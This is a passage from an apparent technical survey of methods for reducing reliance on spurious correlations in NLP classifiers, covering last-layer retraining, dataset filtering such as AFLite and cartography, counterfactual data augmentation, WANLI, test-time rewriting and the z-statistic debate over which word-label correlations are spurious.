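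Class subsampling has a different weakness, which is that it shrinks any small group in the larger class even further. On Waterbirds, cutting the number of landbirds to match the waterbirds left even fewer landbirds on water, and worst-group accuracy fell. On CelebA, the only small group, blond men, is in the smaller class, so subsampling keeps all of its members and helps. The better form of class balancing therefore depends on which class contains the rare groups, and developers who use class balancing to avoid labelling groups may not know which class that is.

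LaBonte and colleagues also found that larger pretrained models generally have higher worst-group accuracy, but only with suitable class balancing. The gains on HANS from better pretraining alone may therefore not extend to datasets with very unequal classes.

### Retraining only the last layer

All the methods so far train the whole network with the correction in place. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, left the network as ordinary training had made it and replaced only its final classifier. The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of the features that the layers below produce. For BERT base with three labels, it has about 2,300 weights out of 110 million. Their method, deep feature reweighting, works as follows:

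1. Train the whole network on the average loss, without group labels.
2. Take a separate set of examples with group labels, keep all of the smallest group, and draw equally many from each of the others.
3. Run these examples through the network and record the features that reach the last layer.
4. Discard the old last layer and train a new one on the recorded features, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
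5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with ten different random draws, and average the resulting weights.

Kirichenko and colleagues used the validation sets for steps 2 to 4. They argue that anyone who has group labels for choosing settings may as well train on them. In MultiNLI the validation set is two fifths the size of the training set, so the smallest group should have about 600 pairs and a balanced sample should have about 3,650 pairs. Only the strength of the penalty still needs tuning, and the new layer takes minutes to train.

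| Method | Examples with group labels | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | None | 65.9% | 82.8% | 55.6% | 92.1% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Validation set | 74.7% | 82.1% | 70.1% | 87.2% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | Validation set | 76.6% | 79.9% | 69.9% | 88.2% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 77.7% | 81.4% | 69.9% | 88.9% |

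Spread Spurious Attribute uses the labelled validation set to guess the groups in the training data. On CivilComments, the three corrections perform almost equally well. On MultiNLI, deep feature reweighting gains 8.8 points on the worst group and loses only 0.7 points of average accuracy, but it is still three points behind group DRO.

### Are the needed features already there?

The method rests on the claim that average-loss training already teaches a network the features it needs for the task, and that the shortcut comes from how the last layer weighs them. The most direct evidence comes from images, where the researchers could remove the cue completely. A model trained on Waterbirds had 73.8% worst-group accuracy on normal pictures and 93.7% on birds against a plain grey background. Another model, which never saw a bird on the wrong background during training, scored 38.4% on normal pictures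 and 94.0% on grey backgrounds, close to the 95.5% scored by a model trained only on grey backgrounds.

Kirichenko and colleagues cite further support from a 2022 follow-up by Izmailov and others, who used last-layer retraining to compare the features learned by different training methods. Features from average-loss training were highly competitive with those from group DRO. This suggests that retraining only the last layer after average-loss training can achieve much of what group DRO achieves by training the whole network.

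The researchers found limits to this claim using images made of two halves. The top half showed a simple digit as the cue, and the bottom half showed the object to classify. When the digit always matched the label, the models relied on it entirely and had 0% worst-group accuracy. A new last layer could still recover the answer if the bottom half was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the training data included a few images whose digit didn't match the label, a new last layer could recover the answer for all three kinds of object. A network may therefore fail to learn a difficult feature if an easy cue always matches the label.

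No comparable test exists for negation words, because removing a negation changes the meaning of the sentence. For text, the accuracy after retraining shows that BERT's features contain much of the information needed to classify the rare groups. They may not contain all of it, since accuracy on MultiNLI is still lower than with group DRO. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network can discard important information before the last layer. They train the new classifier on selected features from all layers and report significantly higher worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

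### Why unbalanced data sometimes seemed to work

In 2023 researchers reported that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out examples were as unbalanced as the training data. They called this a "free lunch" because the retraining needed no group labels. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested two explanations for the improvement in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

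The first explanation was neural collapse, in which long training pulls the features of all training examples with the same label towards a single point. Large groups would determine where that point lies, so the original last layer would suit them best. Held-out examples would not have collapsed, so a new layer trained on them might separate the labels more fairly. Hill and colleagues rejected this explanation after measuring the spread of the features. They found no complete collapse on any of four datasets, even after more than three times the usual training, and the spread was similar for training and held-out examples.

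The second explanation was that the held-out data had been better balanced than it seemed. To test this, they kept the total number of examples constant and varied the small groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the large ones, separately for the first training and the retraining. Retraining helped substantially only when the held-out data was more balanced than the original training data, and did harm when the held-out data was less balanced. On CivilComments, a model with a retrained last layer had nearly the same worst-group accuracy as a model trained entirely on data with the same balance as the retraining data (correlation above 0.9).

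Without any balancing of the data, retraining never clearly improved on average-loss training. On MultiNLI, where the classes are already equally common, average-loss training beat every version of retraining that did not balance the groups. The 8.8-point gain from deep feature reweighting on this dataset must therefore come mostly from balancing the groups.

Much of the gain from retraining the last layer came from a weak starting point. The 2023 study first trained its models with class upsampling, which LaBonte and colleagues later found to collapse on CelebA and CivilComments, so retraining partly repaired that damage. The repair is useful in itself, since Hill and colleagues found that retraining the last layer on class-balanced data brings a collapsed model back to about the level of the best class-balanced training.

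Another method from 2023, automatic feature reweighting, balances the groups indirectly. It gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

$$e^{-\gamma \hat{p}}$$

where p̂ is the probability that the first model gave to the right label and γ is a setting. It also corrects for unequal class sizes. With γ = 4, an example to which the model gave 5% counts 37 times as much as one to which it gave 95%. The idea is the same as in Just Train Twice, applied only to the last layer, and it depends in the same way on the first model's mistakes falling in the rare groups.

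### Finer groups

Worst-group accuracy depends on the choice of groups. Each of the 16 groups in CivilComments combines one of eight identities with one of two labels, so a model could do well on comments about women and on comments about Muslims, but badly on comments about Muslim women. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* adds a group for each of the 28 pairs of identities with each label, which makes 56 new groups and 72 in total.

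| Method | Worst of 16 groups | Worst of 72 groups | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 57.2% | 52.8% | 4.4 |
| CVaR DRO | 60.2% | 56.5% | 3.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 69.4% | 60.5% | 8.9 |
| Class upsampling | 67.7% | 61.9% | 5.8 |
| Bitrate-constrained DRO, first version | 68.7% | 62.9% | 5.8 |
| Bitrate-constrained DRO, second version | 68.9% | 62.5% | 6.4 |
| Group DRO | 70.0% | 63.0% | 7.0 |

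Every method drops, including group DRO, the only one in the table that used group labels for the training data. Some of the drop is unavoidable, because the 72 groups include the original 16, so a given model's lowest score can only fall or stay the same, and accuracy in very small groups varies more by chance. The differences between methods are more informative. Just Train Twice was 12.2 points ahead of average-loss training on the 16 groups but only 7.7 points ahead on the 72, where it fell behind class upsampling. Group DRO's lead shrank from 12.8 to 10.2 points. Part of the improvement on the standard benchmark was therefore specific to the groups it measures.

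One response is to train on finer groups as well. Sagawa and colleagues tried something similar on CelebA, where gender is the cue for hair colour. They replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the correct labels and 37.8% for average-loss training. Group DRO can tolerate groups that are too fine or slightly wrong, at least in a dataset of 162,770 pictures.

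However, the number of groups grows quickly with the number of identities. Eight identities that can occur in any combination give 256 sets of mentions, or 512 groups with two labels. Many of these groups would contain few or no comments, and a network can easily memorise a handful of examples. Later studies tried to find the important groups automatically.

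## 2019 to 2022: filtering and rewriting training examples

From 2019, researchers also tried changing the training data without first naming a cue or labelling groups. They either discarded examples that looked too easy or had people rewrite them.

### Removing what a simple classifier can predict

AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", discards the examples whose labels are easiest to predict. The algorithm first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), which used it to build a dataset of fill-in-the-blank questions. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, then tested it on existing datasets. It works as follows:

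1. Fine-tune a language model on a small sample of the data (a tenth of SNLI, for example), and do not use that sample again.
2. Run the remaining examples through the model and record the features that reach its last layer.
3. Split the examples at random, train a linear classifier on the features of one part, and predict the labels of the other part. Repeat this with many different splits.
4. Give each example a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were right.
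5. Remove the k examples with the highest scores, or fewer if not enough of them reach a set threshold.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until fewer than k examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

Suppose AFLite's classifiers could use only the word "never" as a feature in the worked example from the first section. They would get the 950 ordinary pairs right and the 50 exceptions wrong. AFLite would therefore remove ordinary pairs until only about 50 of them remained, and the word would no longer predict the label. Group subsampling would also leave about 100 pairs, 25 from each group, but it needs group labels.

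Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to cut SNLI from 550,000 to 182,000 examples and trained RoBERTa large on the remaining examples. For each word-overlap rule, the table gives accuracy on the HANS pairs where that rule is wrong, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random 182,000 examples | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
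| AFLite's 182,000 examples | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

Training on the filtered data worked much better than training on a random subset of the same size, and better than training on the full dataset. However, the constituent score varied widely between runs (standard deviation 15.2 points). The benefit was mostly limited to HANS. On seven categories of other challenge examples, filtering changed accuracy by between −2.7 and +2.1 points compared with the full dataset.

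A stricter filter left 92,000 training examples and a much harder test set. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, and a version given only the hypothesis fell from 72.0% to 48.5%. Part of the full model's drop occurred because the filter used RoBERTa's own features to decide which examples were easy. When the filter used features from an older, weaker model, RoBERTa still reached 78.9%. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove examples that are easy for legitimate reasons, since an example can get a high predictability score whether the classifier relied on a cue or did the task.

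Reweighting is a milder option that keeps every example. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, estimated the probability P of each label from the hypothesis alone and weighted each example by

$$w = \frac{1}{(1-\epsilon)\,P(y \mid h) + \epsilon}$$

where the small constant ε limits the largest weights. With ε = 0.01, an example whose label the hypothesis predicts with 5% probability counts about 15 times as much as one with 90%. Training on reweighted MultiNLI raised accuracy on JOCI, where the MultiNLI cues are misleading, from 41.2% to 48.6%, but lowered it on MultiNLI from 76.2% to 66.7%.

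### Mapping examples by their training history

AFLite measures how easy an example is for classifiers that haven't trained on it. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, instead followed each example while a model trained on it. After each of E passes over the data, they recorded the probability p that the model gave to the example's label. Confidence is the mean of these probabilities, and variability is their standard deviation:

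$$\hat{\mu}_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_{i,e} \qquad\qquad \hat{\sigma}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} (p_{i,e} - \hat{\mu}_i)^2}$$

The table works this out for three invented examples over five passes.

| Example | Probability of its label after each pass | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction with "never" | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Entailment with "never" | 0.20, 0.70, 0.35, 0.85, 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
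| Obvious entailment mislabelled as contradiction | 0.10, 0.05, 0.03, 0.04, 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The contradiction is "easy to learn". The entailment with "never" is "ambiguous", which might happen when the cue and the meaning point to different labels. The mislabelled pair is "hard to learn", and it has the same variability as the contradiction because the model is consistently wrong about it.

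Swayamdipta and colleagues then used different methods to select a third of each dataset, trained RoBERTa-large from scratch on each selection, and tested the resulting models on data from a different source.

| Training data | Test data | All examples | Random third | Hardest third | Most ambiguous third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | WSC (pronoun puzzles) | 86.0% | 85.6% | 87.2% | 87.6% |
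| SNLI | NLI Diagnostics | 61.8% | 60.4% | 62.0% | 63.5% |
| MultiNLI | NLI Diagnostics | 65.0% | 64.6% | 65.3% | 66.9% |
| QNLI (question answering) | Adversarial SQuAD | 81.7% | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.9% |

Training on the ambiguous third beat training on the full dataset every time, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary test data except on WinoGrande, where it fell by one point. For WinoGrande, the researchers also trained on the third with the highest confidence, which gave only 83.9% on WSC, and on a third selected by AFLite, which gave 86.6%.

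However, the gains are small. NLI Diagnostics has 1,104 examples, so the 1.7-point gain with SNLI is about 19 more correct answers. The NLI scores are also the best of three runs rather than averages. None of these tests isolates a single cue as HANS does, so they are only indirect evidence that training on ambiguous examples makes models rely less on shortcuts.

Easy examples were also necessary. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the most ambiguous 17% or less of WinoGrande, it did no better than guessing. Replacing a tenth of the 17% subset with easy examples was enough for training to succeed. The method also saves no computing time at first, because drawing the map requires training a model on the full dataset.

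A model's low confidence in a label can indicate that the label is wrong. The researchers deliberately flipped 1% of the WinoGrande labels, trained a simple classifier to recognise the flipped examples from the model's confidence, and applied it to the original data. It flagged about 15,000 of SNLI's 500,000 examples. In a hand-checked sample, 76% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 4% of the others. A filter that keeps difficult examples can therefore concentrate wrong labels, as Just Train Twice does. The flagged examples are 3% of SNLI, but they would make up 16% if a filter reduced the dataset to 92,000 examples and kept all of them.

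### Rewriting a text until its label changes

Filtering can only select from what annotators have already written. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to create the missing examples. Workers received a text and a new label, and had to edit the text to fit the label while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" in a film review to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Kaushik and colleagues added the edited texts to the training data, whereas contrast sets use the same kind of edit for testing.

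The method relies on the words that workers leave unchanged. Models trained on the original reviews treated "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. Workers kept these words when they reversed a review's verdict, so each word then appeared about equally often with both labels, and nobody had to identify the cues beforehand.

The researchers collected edits for 2,440 film reviews, 1,707 of them for training. For NLI, they collected four edits of each of 1,666 SNLI training pairs. For each of the other two labels, one edit changed only the premise to fit the label and another changed only the hypothesis. An edit took four to five minutes and cost $0.65. The table compares models trained on 1,707 reviews plus their edits with models trained on the same total number of unedited reviews. The Bi-LSTM is a small recurrent network without pretraining.

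| Model | Training reviews | Original test reviews | Edited test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM | Unedited only | 80.4% | 59.6% |
| Bi-LSTM | Half edited | 81.5% | 92.0% |
| BERT | Unedited only | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| BERT | Half edited | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The same workers edited the test and training reviews under the same instructions, so a model could score well on the edited test reviews partly by learning how those workers edit. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. Unedited reviews and posts are a better test, and training on the edits raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp.

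For NLI, the edits reduced hypothesis-only accuracy from 60.2% to 44.0% at equal dataset size. The drop is largely a result of the design, because editing only the premise leaves the same hypothesis with three different labels. BERT's accuracy rose from 44.6% to 64.6% on pairs with edited premises but fell from 77.8% to 73.5% on ordinary SNLI. Kaushik and colleagues did not test these models on NLI data from another source.

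### Why narrow edits can strengthen other cues

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on 8,300 SNLI pairs, made up of 1,700 originals and their edited versions, and separately on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. Both models did better on MultiNLI than one trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but the model trained with edits did no better than the one trained on ordinary pairs. It also did worse than the model trained on the originals alone when the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" was added to hypotheses to test reliance on negation.

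This is partly because small edits add little variety. The edited dataset contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary one. Huang and colleagues also cite evidence that workers take about as long to edit an example as to write a new one, so editing doesn't save money.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that counterfactual edits can teach a model to ignore relevant words that were left unchanged. For example, given a premise about two children eating pizza, a worker turns the entailed hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears once with each label, as an irrelevant word would, so these examples teach the model that only the verb matters. It may then miss the contradiction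 when "two" becomes "three".

They analysed this in a linear model with one set of features that define the task and another that forms the cue. Let m be the share of the task's signal that lies in the features workers edit. After training on the edits, the model ignores both the cue and the unedited task features. Its error, measured as the mean squared difference from a model that uses all the task features and no cue, is

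$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{m}{1+m}$$

Without edits, the error is 1/6, so editing helps only if m is above one half. Joshi and He put the threshold at about 0.77, but their proof omits the correlation between edited and unedited task features, which exists because both depend on the label. The formula above includes it. By either threshold, edits that cover only a small part of the task cause more error than the cue they remove.

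Experiments with SNLI supported this. Joshi and He sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 700 original examples plus 700 edits of a single type. The model trained on edits that only insert words scored 79.3% on new insertions but 55.0% on edits that add or remove a negation. A model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples scored 69.3% on those negation edits. Including more types of edit in the same number of examples improved accuracy on MultiNLI. Edits of one type did no noticeable harm when they made up only a tenth of a larger training set.

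Narrow edits can also strengthen a cue directly, because workers who must change a label with little effort reuse familiar edits. Suppose 100 hypotheses contain a negation and 60 of them are contradictions. If workers turn 50 other hypotheses into contradictions by inserting "not", the share of contradictions among negated hypotheses rises from 60% to 73%. Joshi and He found such an increase in the real edits, and also found that hypotheses with high word overlap were more often entailments after editing. Training on edited data gave 55.7% accuracy on MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, compared with 63.3% for the same amount of ordinary data.

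The edits helped most when data was scarce and the model was weak. On MultiNLI, they helped only with fewer than about 2,000 training examples. With the full set, BERT gained an insignificant half point (60.2% against 59.7%), while RoBERTa lost almost four points (70.0% against 73.8%). The results for film reviews are more encouraging, perhaps because reviewers usually express their verdict in many places, so workers have to change several features at once.

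In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to make larger, more varied changes to film reviews. In some settings, the model's rewrites were better training data than the human edits. *PairCFR* (2024) keeps the human edits but uses contrastive learning, which trains a model by comparing examples with each other.

### New examples modelled on ambiguous ones

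WANLI combines dataset cartography with text generation. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, wanted more examples like the ambiguous ones in MultiNLI, which they thought likely to include exceptions to known cues. They built the dataset in four stages:

1. Take an example from the most ambiguous quarter of MultiNLI and find the four examples with the same label that a trained model represents most similarly.
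2. Show all five to GPT-3 and have it write new examples that follow the same pattern.
3. Run each new example through copies of the trained model saved after each pass, and keep the half on which the predictions vary most.
4. Have two crowd workers label each remaining example, with the option of revising or discarding it.

For instance, a MultiNLI pair about a 5 percent chance of no defect and a 95 percent chance of a defect led GPT-3 to write "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and "99 percent of the seats were occupied". GPT-3 only had to copy the pattern, because people assigned the label. Workers revised 3.54% of the 107,885 examples in the resulting dataset. In pilot studies, workers who revised more freely reintroduced the familiar artifacts.

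RoBERTa large did better on all eight outside test sets after training on WANLI than after training on MultiNLI, which is four times as large. The table shows results for three of these test sets, along with the result of combining the two datasets.

| Training data | Examples | HANS | Adversarial NLI | NLI Diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 393,000 | 78.1% | 32.4% | 68.5% |
| MultiNLI and WANLI | 496,000 | 82.0% | 36.8% | 71.6% |
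| WANLI | 103,000 | 89.3% | 41.1% | 72.7% |

Adding MultiNLI to WANLI made the results worse, so the benefit did not come from more data. Another generated dataset, filtered by z-statistic to remove cues, raised the HANS score only to 80.5% when added to MultiNLI.

WANLI has cues of its own. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6% on it, compared with 49.6% on an equally large part of MultiNLI and about 33% for guessing. Proebsting and Poliak later found much higher scores when language models wrote hypotheses for given labels. But a premise-only classifier scored 42.9% on WANLI, whereas the premise alone can't predict the label in MultiNLI because each premise appears with all three labels. Words such as "second" and "was" also correlate with particular labels in WANLI for no obvious reason. Only 15% of its examples are contradictions, which were hard to generate with GPT-3.

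Liu and colleagues could not afford to rebuild the dataset with one stage left out, so it is unclear how much the ambiguous starting examples, GPT-3's more varied writing and the human labels each contributed to the improvement.

### Rewriting at test time

All these methods require retraining. In October 2026, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, left the trained model unchanged and rewrote the texts it had to classify. Their edits change the cue and are meant to leave the correct label the same. If the cue is the gender of a person in a biography, an editor produces one version about a man and one about a woman. The final prediction is a weighted average of the model's predictions M on all versions:

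$$f(x) = \sum_{s} w_s(x)\, M(x_s)$$

Here x_s is the text with the cue set to value s, and the weights w add up to one. The original cue no longer affects the result if the weights do not depend on it.

The best weight for each value is the probability that it accompanied this content in the training data. Suppose a model learns to judge whether solutions to maths problems are correct, with correct and incorrect solutions equally common, and each problem comes with a user's opinion that matches the truth 95% of the time. If a solution has an 80% chance of being correct based on its content alone, the model should put that chance at 98.7% when the user approves and 17.4% when the user disapproves. The plain average of these is 58%. But in training, 77% of such solutions came with approval and 23% with disapproval, and weighting by these shares gives exactly 80%.

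Someone who has only the trained model cannot look up these shares, so Matton and colleagues estimate them from the probability the model assigns to each edited text. This works only if fine-tuning taught the model to predict the texts as well as the labels. Their combined method, Select-CTTA, runs three checks on unlabelled data to decide whether to use these estimates or weight all versions equally. They prove that, under their assumptions, any fixed weights rank texts in the right order, although the probabilities may be wrong, like the 58% above.

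The experiments tested six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on maths solutions accompanied by a user's opinion and on biographies of attorneys and paralegals. The cue agreed with the label 95% of the time in the training data, and the test data reversed the association. The scores are AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

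| Task | What fine-tuning predicted | No correction | Select-CTTA | Fine-tuned on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions | Text and label | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Maths solutions | Label only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Occupations | Text and label | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupations | Label only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

Rewriting at test time practically matched fine-tuning on balanced data for occupations. For maths solutions, it did slightly better in one setting and clearly worse in the other. Rewriting also gave less reliable probabilities when fine-tuning had covered only the labels. Confidence then differed from accuracy by an average of about 15 points on both tasks, compared with 7 to 8 points after balanced training.

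Unlike filtering, the method requires knowing the cue and all its possible values. It also needs an editor that changes only the cue. A simple rule could replace the user's opinion, and Claude Opus could change the gender in a biography, but removing a negation from an NLI example would usually change the correct label.

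## 2021 to 2022: the dispute over which correlations are spurious

Researchers had built these corrections without agreeing on what makes a correlation spurious. Most would say that "sleeping" correlates with contradiction in SNLI only because of how the crowdworkers wrote their sentences. But "amazing" correlates with positive film reviews because reviewers use the word to praise films. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed that every correlation between a single word and a label in a language-understanding task is spurious, including both of these.

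### No single word should predict the label

Their argument starts from the fact that the meaning of a text depends on how its words combine. "Amazing" can appear in a negated sentence, in a sarcastic one, or in a remark about something other than the film, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. They call a task a competency problem if every label is equally likely given any single feature:

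$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{|Y|}$$

Here xᵢ is the presence of a feature, such as a word, and |Y| is the number of labels. With NLI's three labels, each word should therefore appear with each label a third of the time. Only combinations of words then give information about the label.

Gardner and colleagues accept that real reviews don't follow the rule, since "amazing" is more common in positive ones, and that a developer who only wants to sort reviews can usefully exploit this. But the correlation depends on how often reviewers are sarcastic or negate the word, which can differ between websites. A model that is right because sarcasm is rare has not shown that it can recognise sarcasm, so a dataset meant to test understanding should not let the word predict the label. With this rule, researchers also don't have to decide word by word which correlations are legitimate.

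### How a small bias becomes measurable

Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer as someone who draws examples from an unbiased source with two equally common labels. Whenever the writer draws a negative example containing a certain word, they reject it with probability r and draw again. Of 100 draws with the word, all 50 positive ones survive, but only 50 × (1 − r) of the negative ones. The share of positive examples among those with the word is then

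$$p(\text{positive} \mid \text{word}) = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

If the writer rejects one in ten such examples, the share rises from 50% to 52.6%. If the writer rejects half, it rises to 66.7%. The researchers acknowledge that nobody writes this way, but they consider it a reasonable approximation of the result. Hiring more writers helps if their habits cancel out, but not if they all picked up the same habit from the instructions.

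More data from the same writers leaves the share unchanged and makes the bias easier to detect. The z-statistic measures how far a word's observed share of a label, p̂, lies from the expected share p₀, in units of the variation that chance alone would produce over n occurrences:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0 (1 - p_0) / n}}$$

Suppose there are three labels, so p₀ is one third, and 40% of the examples with a certain word carry the same label. With 90 examples, that is 36 instead of the 30 expected by chance, and z is about 1.3. With 900 examples, it is 360 instead of 300, and z is about 4.2. Pointwise mutual information is the same in both cases because it depends only on the proportions.

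The significance threshold depends on how many words are tested. For a single word, z exceeds 2.33 by chance 1% of the time. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so this threshold would flag about 280 of them even if none had a real link to the label. Gardner and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of tests and raises the threshold to about 4.96. The word with 900 examples no longer passes. The table shows how the test behaves as a word becomes more common.

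| Occurrences of the word | z if 40% have the same label | Share needed for significance among 28,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1.3 | 58.0% |
| 900 | 4.2 | 41.1% |
| 9,000 | 13.4 | 35.8% |
| 90,000 | 42.4 | 34.1% |

In a large dataset, the test therefore flags common words with very slight deviations. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the highest z for "neutral", and "there" has the highest for "entailment". A high z is strong evidence that a correlation exists, but it doesn't measure how much a model could gain from it. Gardner and colleagues also found far fewer significant words in a random quarter of SNLI and took this as support for their prediction that larger datasets have more artifacts. But the labels of examples containing a given word are split in about the same proportions in a random quarter as in the whole dataset, so the number of significant words falls mainly because the test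 has less data with which to detect deviations.

Comparing datasets of equal size avoids this problem. The "ambiguous" examples that dataset cartography selects from SNLI had far fewer significant words than the same number of random examples, although the method doesn't use a list of words to look for.

To see whether models learn these slight correlations, the researchers gave fine-tuned models one-word inputs. For each label, they compared the probability the model gave that label on the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. With a model trained on SNLI, the probability was higher for the high-z words by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On the much smaller RTE dataset, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points. The models had picked up the correlations, but a one-word input contains no other evidence, so the test can't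 show how much the word matters in a full sentence.

Gardner and colleagues also proved that, under strong assumptions about independence, edited texts are free of word cues if the edits change the label half the time. In edited questions from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the label changed in 43% of cases for the median word, and almost all words passed the test. Edits to film reviews always changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many cues as the originals. These results are for the edited texts alone, and training on them together with the originals can still cancel a cue such as "horror".

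### An audit with the z-statistic

In *CKBP v2*, Fang, Do and colleagues (2023) used the statistic to check a new evaluation set of about 5,000 statements about everyday events, which four experts had labelled as plausible or implausible. Only 22% were plausible, so for each word they compared how often each label appeared with that label's overall share of the set, instead of with one half. They ignored words that occurred fewer than 20 times. The test flagged 83 of 3,852 words, and they concluded that the set has relatively few artifacts.

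That conclusion is partly a result of the small dataset. Correcting for 3,852 tests raises the threshold to about 4.56. Since 78% of all statements are implausible, a word would need to occur about 75 times to be flagged as a cue for "implausible", even if every statement containing it had that label. Most words in a dataset this small probably occur less often than that.

### Generating data and filtering it

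Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, turned the statistic into a correction. They applied it to words and word pairs, the length of the hypothesis, its overlap with the premise, and the prediction of a hypothesis-only classifier. The method works as follows:

1. Fine-tune GPT-2 on an NLI dataset to write a premise, a label and a hypothesis, and penalise it for hypotheses that fit the wrong label.
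2. Filter the original dataset as in step 4, then train the generator further to produce examples like the accepted ones and to avoid the features that led to rejections.
3. Generate millions of examples, and keep those whose label a separate NLI model gives more than 95% probability.
4. Go through the examples in batches. For each label, find the 20 features with the highest z among the examples accepted so far, and reject any new example that combines one of these features with that label.

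Without step 2, the filter would have rejected about 85% of the examples generated from SNLI, because the generator had learned the cues too.

In the original SNLI, the highest z was 436, for the prediction of the hypothesis-only classifier. In the filtered version it was 17.5, still well above the threshold of about 5 that Gardner and colleagues had used. The table shows BERT base's accuracy on the SNLI test set and on its "hard" part, the examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

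| Training data | Examples | SNLI | Hard part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI | 549,000 | 90.5% | 80.3% |
| Filtered SNLI | 127,000 | 84.9% | 80.5% |
| Original SNLI and examples generated without step 2 | 1,142,000 | 90.7% | 80.9% |
| Original SNLI and examples generated with step 2 | 1,142,000 | 90.7% | 81.5% |
| Original SNLI and filtered examples generated with step 2 | 1,142,000 | 90.7% | 81.8% |
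| Filtered SNLI and filtered examples generated with step 2 | 928,000 | 88.1% | 82.8% |

Filtering the original data to less than a quarter of its size left performance on the hard examples almost unchanged. The best result came from combining filtering with new examples, which lowered the score on the full test set by 2.4 points. The differences between neighbouring rows are mostly about as large as the variation between training runs, so the contribution of each step is uncertain. A product of experts trained on the original SNLI reached 82.9% on the hard examples without any new data, and combining it with the filtered data gave 84.5%.

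The gains on HANS look larger, but part of BERT's gain comes from a low starting point. BERT scored 54.4% after training on MultiNLI and 67.7% after training on the filtered and extended version. In the earlier studies of cue-only models, uncorrected BERT had scored 61% to 62% and the corrected models reached up to 69%, so the new data did about as well as those corrections. With RoBERTa large, another version of the new data raised the HANS score by only 2.9 points, from 75.7%.

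### Correlation and dependence can come apart

The filter treats every correlation as a defect, an assumption that replies published in 2022 disputed. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) compared the filter's rule with a causal standard, under which a correlation between a word and a label is spurious if changing the word would not change the label. He used a tiny artificial language whose sentences name a food and judge it, such as "the pizza was delicious".

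Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 75% of sentences about pizza are positive. "Pizza" then predicts the label, but replacing it with "sushi" never changes the sentiment of a sentence. A model that learned this correlation would fail on reviews by people who prefer sushi. This correlation is spurious under both the rule and the causal standard.

The reverse case involves four sentences that occur equally often:

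- "It was great" (positive)
- "It wasn't great" (negative)
- "It was disappointing" (negative)
- "It wasn't disappointing" (positive)

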